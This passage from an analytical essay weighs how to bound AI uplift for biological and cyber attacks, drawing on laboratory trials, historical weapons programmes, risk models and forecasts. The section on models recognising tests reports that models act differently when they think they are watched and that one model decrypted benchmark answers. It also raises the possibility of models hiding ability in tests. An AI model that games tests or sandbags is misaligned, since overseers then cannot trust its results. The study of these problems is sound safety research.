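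Anthropic could be criticized this way partly because it had disclosed more than its competitors. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't given clear risk thresholds for any of their individual biology tests. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Opus 4, because the evidence made serious uplift plausible but didn't establish it.

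### Whether an expert is still an upper bound

Models already outperform specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments, which casts doubt on using Karnofsky's expert adviser as a ceiling on AI help. Ho and Berg report that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, and *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.4% a year later.

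These results are less decisive than they look. A model that scores 57.4% still gets more than four in ten questions wrong, and a beginner may not be able to tell which ones. A human adviser who knows less could be more useful by admitting uncertainty or asking to see what the beginner has done, but the test doesn't measure either behavior.

Anthropic's more recent exercises come closer to real research. The company ran them with Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so tests of Mythos give a better idea of what someone could get from Fable if those safeguards failed.

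Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, quotes the main results. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the slightly older Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, so by this estimate the model made the work about seven and a half times faster.

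No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it exaggerated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Some of the teams' difficulties came from the software around the model, so the same model may be capable of more with better tools than it showed in this exercise.

A single expert advising by phone is no longer a safe upper bound, because that person couldn't do three weeks of reading and calculation in two days. But the expert might still be the better judge of whether a plan would work. An assessor who wants a ceiling therefore has to assume an adviser with the model's speed and breadth and the best specialist's judgement.

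Anthropic relies on these weaknesses of judgement in deciding that its models haven't reached the higher biology threshold, for novel weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model hadn't overcome several failings that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these limit its ability to stand in for scarce human experts. This is also an inability argument, and it depends on a small number of people. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the key evaluations and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also suggests that one automated test drew out less than the model could do, and objects that Anthropic didn't ask anyone outside the company to check its conclusion about the threshold.

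Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of that threshold, but wants to know what result would have crossed it. METR had asked OpenAI much the same question a year earlier. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' weaknesses. That is a fair worry whenever a model falls below a threshold only because of a few specific weaknesses.

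For steps that need only information, an assessor can set the chance of success at 100% instead of measuring it. A ceiling is harder to set for hands-on steps. Karnofsky's proposed experiment, in which volunteers message a human expert, would show how much expert coaching helps people with practical work. The result would be a good estimate for today's models but a less reliable ceiling for later ones, which could exceed it if they coached better than the expert.

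### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested. But a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave differently in the two. OpenAI's idea of a conservative upper bound for sandbagging is meant to address that possibility.

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in mid-2026, it reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish the two, though the effect on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

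Anthropic's investigators examine a model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and an automated judge scores how far recognition of a test shaped what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2 reached the level at which recognition influenced an actual choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how to correct the results.

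*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with one added line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment shows that a model's results can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, which makes a tested maximum less trustworthy. It measured cheating, though, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would hide an ability in a biology test. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

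When Anthropic measured how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, it tested a version of the model with less safety training. This method addresses only open refusals. It wouldn't necessarily reveal a model that appeared to cooperate while performing below its ability.

A model that recognises a test can also score higher as a result. BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking the test and decrypted the answers. When setting a ceiling, a score that is too high is a less serious mistake than one that is too low, because the result is still an upper bound, though higher than necessary. Either mistake would make a bottom-up estimate inaccurate.

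Suppose the engine adviser can diagnose 90 faults out of 100 but gives only 60 correct answers when it detects a test. An assessor who relies on the test result will estimate the amateur's chance of success at 3%, when it is really 4.5%. Assuming a perfect diagnosis instead gives a ceiling of 5%, which doesn't depend on how the adviser behaves in the test.

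## How firmly materials, skills and detection hold attackers back

The 5% ceiling on the engine repair holds even if the adviser hides its ability in a test, but not if the adviser can also coach the amateur through fitting the part. Whenever assessors lower a ceiling to allow for a barrier, they assume that AI does not weaken that barrier.

The main barriers to biological attacks are practical skill, access to materials and the risk of detection. Researchers have run several trials on skill but disagree about what the results mean. The evidence on materials and detection is mostly historical.

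### Plans and answers on a screen

In the early trials, people only wrote plans. RAND reported in January 2024 that teams planning a hypothetical biological attack did about as well with the internet alone as with the language models of the time. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 50 biology students and 50 specialists with PhDs, and found an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

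The UK government's AI Security Institute has since found a larger effect. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for a virology task.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran a broader trial with SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with only the internet got about 5% right, and those who could also use several leading models of 2025 got about 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy was roughly three and a half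 times as high with the models, a rise of 12 percentage points.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results, though the experts worked without AI and had at most half an hour per question. The models on their own often scored higher than the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, the experts 33% and the novices using models 25%. Zhang and colleagues think many novices relied on the models too little, and found that those who deferred to them more tended to do better.

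One set of tasks was an exception: the group with AI scored slightly lower (53%) than the group without it (58%) when the researchers gave everyone the research paper containing the key information. This suggests that much of the models' value on other tasks came from finding the right information. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

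### Eight weeks in a laboratory

METR points out in its essay on the 153-novice trial that even after models began to outscore virologists on written tests, nobody knew whether a beginner could use the models' answers to do laboratory work. The research group Active Site ran the trial to find out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. They had training in safety and in the general use of AI models, but none in the tasks themselves. A randomly chosen half had only the internet. The others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' automated safety filters.

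Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both rates were well below what forecasters had expected. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result, as Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The result is statistically consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. So the trial is good evidence against a tenfold uplift from those models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

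More detailed measures favoured AI. On the core task that most people managed, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. From all this evidence combined, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

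An assessor setting a ceiling would need to use the 2.6 figure, which applies only to novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had earlier run a much smaller pilot. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience to attempt a common three-day procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still give the ChatGPT group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. The paper reports a final total of three for the internet-only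 group, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two.

The Los Alamos staff helped anyone who got stuck, and afterwards judged the procedure too easy to be a good test. If most people succeed without AI, it has little room to improve their results. Active Site's core tasks, by contrast, were so hard that almost everyone failed with or without AI. The pilot also gave a reason for caution about AI advice on equipment, because in early sessions a version of ChatGPT that took visual and audio input kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

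| Trial | What it measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 5% | 17% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Whole procedure, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Core task with the most successes | 55% | 69% |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. If so, the ceiling method would be well suited to this risk, because the need for physical work would keep the ceiling low however good the model's information was.

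### Bad advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the Active Site participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The reanalysis makes it harder to separate hands-on skill from information. At the start of one core task, participants had to choose the right items from a supplied set and the right method for using them, a decision that needed no manual skill.

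The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right items. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main bottleneck. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong items and then used those in the laboratory. The reanalysis found that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked on their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

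The share of novices who can get past the hands-on barrier may be nearly twice the 21% implied by the original figures. An assessor who used those figures might have expected the barrier to hold at 21% for years. The rest of the apparent difficulty came from bad plans, and the models had frequently given incorrect advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better.

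If today's models had given a workable plan to all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it, roughly double the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right choice may also have worked more carefully in the laboratory. We can't tell from the reanalysis how those with a bad plan would have done with a good one. Even with a workable plan, 17 of 29 people failed, so a good deal of the skill barrier remains.

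Current models still have weaknesses. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading AI systems the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The scoring treats the laboratory's actual decision as correct, though it may not always have been. One-sentence hints also showed that the models had the necessary knowledge, so an experienced user who knew what to ask might get much better advice than a beginner.

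### What the weapons programmes lacked

The argument that tacit knowledge protects us comes largely from studies of past weapons programmes. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits Kathleen Vogel's work with identifying the role of tacit knowledge when the usual view was that scientific advances were steadily making biological weapons easier to build. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since developed the case at length. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that such programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

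In one of the main examples, Soviet scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce it. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the procedure to the new site took three years of further experiments. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from this history that instructions from an AI model would not be enough on their own, even if they contained no errors.

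On this account, instructions always leave out several kinds of knowledge. A person may be unaware of the habits that make their experiments work. A team can have knowledge that no single member holds, and may lose it when the members separate. How an organisation divides its work also affects what people learn from one another. An AI adviser might replace a missing colleague's explanations, but would be less able to replace years of working together.

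The usual example outside government is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed even though it had money and members with scientific training. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) similarly concludes from past programmes, including the former US and Soviet ones, that gathering the information and expertise needed for a weapon did not guarantee success. In 1995, however, the cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. A group blocked from biological attacks may therefore turn to another kind of attack, and an assessment limited to biology would miss the resulting deaths.

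These cases are few and all predate modern AI. State programmes also set out to produce weapons on a military scale, so their delays don't show how long a smaller project would take. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably reply that a covert group starts with less expertise and has worse conditions for learning. But nobody can tell from the histories how much faster the Kazakh plant would have progressed with an always-available AI adviser that had read everything its designers wrote down.

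Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that beginners can't recognise wrong advice, and the Active Site trial supports this part of the argument, since many participants followed wrong advice. A George Mason University (2024) summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work adds that using new tools takes new expertise. This fits the trial's finding that participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could check for a link. In the computer-based trial, however, the expertise that novices lacked may have been little more than a willingness to accept the model's answer. A beginner's inability to spot mistakes also matters less as models make fewer of them.

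Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to starting from worst cases, arguing that this can hide the trouble real users have with AI advice, and wants assessors to watch scientists working with AI instead. The criticism is fair if an assessor stops at the worst case, but those who go on to examine the barriers need these same observations.

### SecureBio's case against relying on inexperience

In October 2026, SecureBio published the most direct challenge to this tradition, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. In it, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt one to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure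 can take years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but object that people treat the easy skills as if they were equally hard to acquire.

Jia and colleagues point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence that someone working alone could, because most of those students had teachers.

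Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and depends on muscle memory and the senses. The Active Site results only partly support this view. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with one core task because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of those without AI managed it. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so watching others work apparently replaced some of what a mentor provides. Anthropic's eight-person pilot had also produced surprisingly good results among people without AI. But only about 6% of Active Site's participants completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inexperience is a minor obstacle.

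Much of the disagreement is about what an attacker would have to do. Jia and colleagues discuss procedures for producing a pathogen, and believe that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts every stage up to a working weapon, and criticises assessments that stop at the first. If Jia and colleagues are right about the simplest route, the years it takes to acquire expert judgement offer little protection. If the later stages are also necessary, an attacker needs a much wider range of skills. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds differ in the same way. OpenAI's covers creating a biological threat and Anthropic's also covers deploying one, so an assessor could give more weight to tacit knowledge under Anthropic's definition.

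A single discount for "tacit knowledge" is too crude. An assessor needs separate figures for skills that take weeks to learn and skills that take years, and evidence that the attack requires the latter. Some of those figures will go out of date for reasons other than better AI advice. An article from the University of Cambridge suggests that AI could erode the tacit knowledge barrier, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

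### Whether help to experts matters more

Both laboratory trials recruited only novices. Some biosecurity writers think this is the wrong group to study, because people with some training know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. OpenAI's 2024 study provides weak support for this view. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of specialists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

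The objection has some historical support. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had university training, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Trained people may also be the first to benefit as models improve. If so, a developer that waited for novices to succeed in trials could miss an earlier rise in risk.

The best reply is that novices far outnumber skilled people. In the engine example, the adviser adds 4 percentage points to an amateur's chance of success and 80 to a mechanic's. If a hundred amateurs attempt a repair for every mechanic who does, the adviser produces four extra successful repairs by amateurs and 0.8 by mechanics. Amateurs account for more of the increase whenever they outnumber mechanics by more than twenty to one. For attacks, nobody knows how many novices or trained people would actually try. A trained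 attacker might also do more damage with each success.

Assessors therefore can't tell which group matters more by counting the attackers in each, and they need a ceiling for both. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder on which AI adds some of the missing rungs. A state laboratory starts near the top, so it may need only a few more. In August 2026, for instance, researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs and 16 worked, but this took specialists, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work. Similar tools would be of little use to a novice with none of these.

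The ceiling is also harder to lower when the attacker is an expert. An assessor can't subtract much for lack of skill, so a low estimate has to depend almost entirely on how hard the materials are to get and how likely the attacker is to be detected.

### Materials

Nuclear weapons have the strongest materials barrier. AI can't supply enriched uranium or the specialised plants that make it, so CSIS sees no prospect of an ordinary person building a nuclear weapon with AI advice. An assessor can set a very low ceiling on the nuclear risk from such a person without testing any model.

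Sources differ on how far this applies to biology. CSIS thinks that progress there still faces physical chokepoints, because advice can't replace materials and laboratory access. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that governments can control nuclear material, whereas biological work starts from things that occur in nature and uses common equipment, which leaves skill as one of the main barriers. The two positions are compatible, since difficulty with materials could stop many novices and still be much less reliable than nuclear controls. But Romero-Severson and colleagues emphasize skill because they consider materials a weak barrier, so their argument counts against relying on materials to make up for a weak skill barrier.

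The published trials can't settle how firmly access to materials holds attackers back, because none of them measured it. Active Site gave its participants a stocked laboratory and deliberately left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up. Los Alamos also provided everything its volunteers needed. The 6.6% success rate in the Active Site trial therefore applies to people who already have a stocked laboratory. To get an overall rate, an assessor would have to multiply it by the chance that an attacker can acquire and set up such a laboratory. Without evidence for that chance, the cautious choice is to assume it is 100%.

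Policy documents discuss screening of DNA orders more than any other control. The US government issued a screening framework in 2023, and a revision was due in August 2025. CSIS reported in 2026 that the revision was still unfinished, and recommended extending the framework to cover public and private laboratories. The share of attempts that screening stops depends on which rules are in force and how many organisations follow them, so a risk estimate that relies on this share needs updating when either changes.

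Export controls work partly by making skill more important. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that they force a covert programme to collect equipment from many sources, and that the pieces may not work well together. The programme then has to do extra research to adapt them, which exposes gaps in its knowledge and causes delays. If AI made that research easier, the same export controls would cause less delay. An assessor who counts skill and materials as separate barriers could miss this.

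In cybersecurity, the need for materials lowers the worst-case risk estimate much less. CSIS notes that entire operations take place online, where models can work directly with code and networks, and gives this as a reason AI has advanced faster in cybersecurity than in biology. Lowering the estimate for cyber risk has to rely mostly on evidence about defences, which AI is also changing.

### Detection

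The evidence that detection deters biological programmes is also historical. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity led the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo programmes to halt work temporarily, move equipment or even destroy documents and stocks. Such interruptions are especially damaging in biology because the material is sensitive to its surroundings. Fear of discovery also hampers programmes when no inspector is near, because secrecy restricts the exchange of knowledge they depend on.

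An assessor can't derive a probability from this evidence. The examples show that detection can disrupt a programme, but not what share of programmes it stops. The record also leaves out projects that the authorities never discovered, which makes detection look more effective than it is, and people who gave up the idea because they expected to be caught, which makes it look less effective.

AI could weaken detection just by speeding up the work. Suppose the amateur repairs the engine in a rented garage where the landlord forbids repairs and has a 5% chance of noticing in any given week. A twenty-week repair goes unnoticed 36% of the time. If the adviser cuts the work to ten weeks, that rises to 60%, even though the landlord's weekly chance of noticing hasn't changed. An assessor who still used 36% would set the ceiling too low. The laboratory evidence for this effect is slight so far. Active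 Site's AI group finished one task about six days sooner, but the researchers found no significant time saving on the other tasks or on the core sequence as a whole.

CSIS reports that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could in theory make some secret nuclear work less visible. The International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring machine learning to analyse satellite images and inspection data, which could make such work easier to find. CSIS expects commercial AI to advance faster than international monitoring, which usually improves through slow institutional steps. If CSIS is right, detection rates from past decades will overstate the chance of detection for at least the next few years.

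## How much harm remains after the barriers are counted

To estimate the risk, an assessor who knew exactly how well every barrier held would still need to know how many people attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one does. Assessors disagree about how these factors combine. If AI made a dangerous skill ten times easier to learn, expected harm might rise tenfold or hardly change.

One reason is that the help may benefit only some of the people who try. Suppose 100 amateurs and 20 mechanics each attempt an engine repair. The amateurs succeed 1% of the time and the mechanics 20%, so the amateurs repair one engine and the mechanics four. If an adviser makes the amateurs five times as likely to succeed but doesn't help the mechanics, the total rises from five repairs to nine, which is less than double.

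Several studies estimate the remaining harm by assuming that AI has reached some level of ability and then working through the other factors one at a time. Like a worst-case ceiling, they don't require testing a current model first. But they assume help that is well short of perfect and, like SaferAI's models, use best estimates for most of the other figures, so their answers can be too low as well as too high. GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, has published two studies of this kind and a third that works backwards from the damage. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked a similar question in a survey.

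### Six factors in an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers one narrow threat. Between one and five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
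- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, including detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. About 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money, about 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and about 200 million have neither. Without further help from AI, about 20% of the biologists could succeed in the laboratory, compared with about 1% of the science graduates.

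The third factor applies only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. They are probably more capable or determined than average, so Righetti gives them better odds of overcoming the remaining obstacles than the general population.

The laboratory figure depends partly on how long people persist. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey of specialists that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, about 32% would carry on for three months and 8% for a year. Yet the few who would keep going for at least six months account for most of the science graduates' chance of success without AI. AI that helped only people prepared to work for a year would therefore make little difference overall. To raise the group's success rate by much, it would have to speed up beginners within the first three to six months.

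Righetti then imagines two test results. In one, a trial finds that AI lets an extra 10 in 100 science graduates make a known virus within three months, raising their success rate from 1% to 11%. In the other, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that AI this capable would also double the biologists' success rate, and that twice as many people in the two less specialised groups would try because success would look more likely.

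The results, with 90% ranges in brackets, are:

| | Baseline | With the assumed AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry it out | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

These figures come from 100,000 rounds of Monte Carlo simulation, so multiplying the central estimates together does not reproduce them. They also don't account for any safeguards added in response to the new ability.

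The number of capable people grows about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks people outside biology are much less likely to attempt an attack. Counting the people AI has made capable would therefore overstate the increase in risk.

### The number of people who would try

The share of people who would try is among the least certain figures in the model. Righetti estimates it at about 0.3 per million biologists a year and 0.03 per million science graduates. With no direct data, Righetti based these estimates on comparisons with other rare events. Counting past plotters who might have preferred to cause an epidemic if they could have gave about 0.01 per million science graduates, and attempts to assassinate US presidents gave about 0.1 per million. Some specialists in the survey gave answers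 thousands of times higher, but Righetti suspects they misread the question.

Public records may also miss most of the people who intend such attacks. They list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the US intend to use it, which is at least thirty times the recorded rate. Intelligence agencies might narrow this range, but AI developers can't do so by testing their models.

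In the model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the science graduates' laboratory success rises, to about 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one person per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. An assessor who tested only skill could therefore miss most of the increase.

An 11% success rate is an assumption about one possible AI system, so the 1.0% is not a ceiling even for this one kind of attack. Perfect coaching would raise the graduates' laboratory success to 100% and make their part of the risk about nine times larger. The assessor would still have no upper limit on the number of people who would try. Righetti suggests treating the results as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such a system, because they leave out larger groups, states and other kinds of weapon.

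Six specialists and five "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01–1%) to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%), and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers included Kathleen Vogel, whose work drew attention to tacit knowledge in weapons programmes, so Righetti did not limit the review to people who were already alarmed.

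The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft that explained Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards the published ones. Their medians also hide large differences, and in several cases two reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap. The uncertainty grew with each stage of the model. The reviewers' typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand for expected deaths.

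Some of that last range comes from the small chance of an enormous epidemic. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, based on records of natural epidemics. Most of the sources behind it imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cuts the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Expected deaths therefore depend heavily on how much weight an assessor gives to epidemics that large, which have almost never happened.

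### Forecasting a trial, then an outbreak

If specialists supply most of the numbers, it matters how well they can predict the effects of AI. One check comes from the Active Site trial, in which Hong and colleagues gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory with or without AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came out.

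| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who finished all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical respondent expected AI to more than double the success rate, and overestimated the success rate with AI about fivefold. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors. The groups were too small for the differences between them to be statistically significant, but the results give little reason to think that expertise in a subject helps someone predict what AI will do for beginners.

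Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, defined as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Accidental and deliberate releases both counted. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

Respondents then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold gain, their median forecast for an outbreak was 0.7%, a little more than double the original 0.3%.

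The engine example suggests why the increase might be so much smaller than the gain in skill. Suppose a third of the 0.3% came from people like the novices in the trial, and the rest came from laboratory accidents and already skilled attackers. Multiplying only the novices' share by five raises the total to 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded, a tenfold gain, the same split would give 1.2%, close to the respondents' median of 1.3%. The respondents did not report reasoning this way, but their answers roughly fit a belief that novices account for a minority of the risk.

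Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Although most had overestimated AI's help, 30 left their outbreak forecast unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change given how surprising the results were. This makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk, or if respondents expected later models to do better. It could also mean that they had never based their forecasts on anything as specific as a laboratory success rate.

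The forecasters' estimates were much closer together the second time, when they had also seen one another's answers. This agreement may come from shared evidence or from people adjusting their answers to match the group. Events are unlikely to show whether the estimates are accurate, because a year without an outbreak would be likely whether the true chance was 0.02% or 2%.

Respondents did not expect a fivefold gain soon. For repeats of the trial, they predicted a median success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because SecureBio and RAND later found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

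### Computer worms

In cybersecurity, the forecasters erred in the other direction. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another and destroy or lock the data they find. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. They think either could have caused around $100 billion with modest changes.

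Both worms relied on attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked that April. The attacks followed within two months. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment in which people soon used the hardest ingredient once it became freely available. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the ability to write the most powerful kind of exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

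Halstead and Righetti also have evidence about people's willingness to attack, which the bioterrorism model lacks. Between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. Better security has since put such attacks beyond most individuals. If AI removed that obstacle, Halstead and Righetti expect many people would take advantage.

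Their scenario assumes a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to write exploits of this kind. It also assumes that the model has no safeguards and that anyone can download it. These assumptions about access are close to a worst case, but the assumption about ability is not, because three-quarters of the hackers would still fail.

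The calculation divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the probability that its members are able to launch a major worm by the probability that at least one of them is willing. It then combines the classes:

chance of an attack = 1 − (chance that no class attacks)

This is the same calculation as for the thief who can try two ways into a safe. Multiplying the result by the damage from one worm gives the expected damage from the year's first major attack. Halstead and Righetti count only the first attack because it would change what happened afterwards, either by prompting better security or by inspiring imitators.

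Using their own estimates and those of a small group of experts and superforecasters, Halstead and Righetti find that the assumed ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. This calculation does not count any benefit defenders get from AI, and they consider the net effect over time uncertain.

They also asked the group about the total risk directly, without splitting it into parts:

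| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026, with the assumed AI | 41% (3.5 times baseline) | 15% (3 times baseline) |
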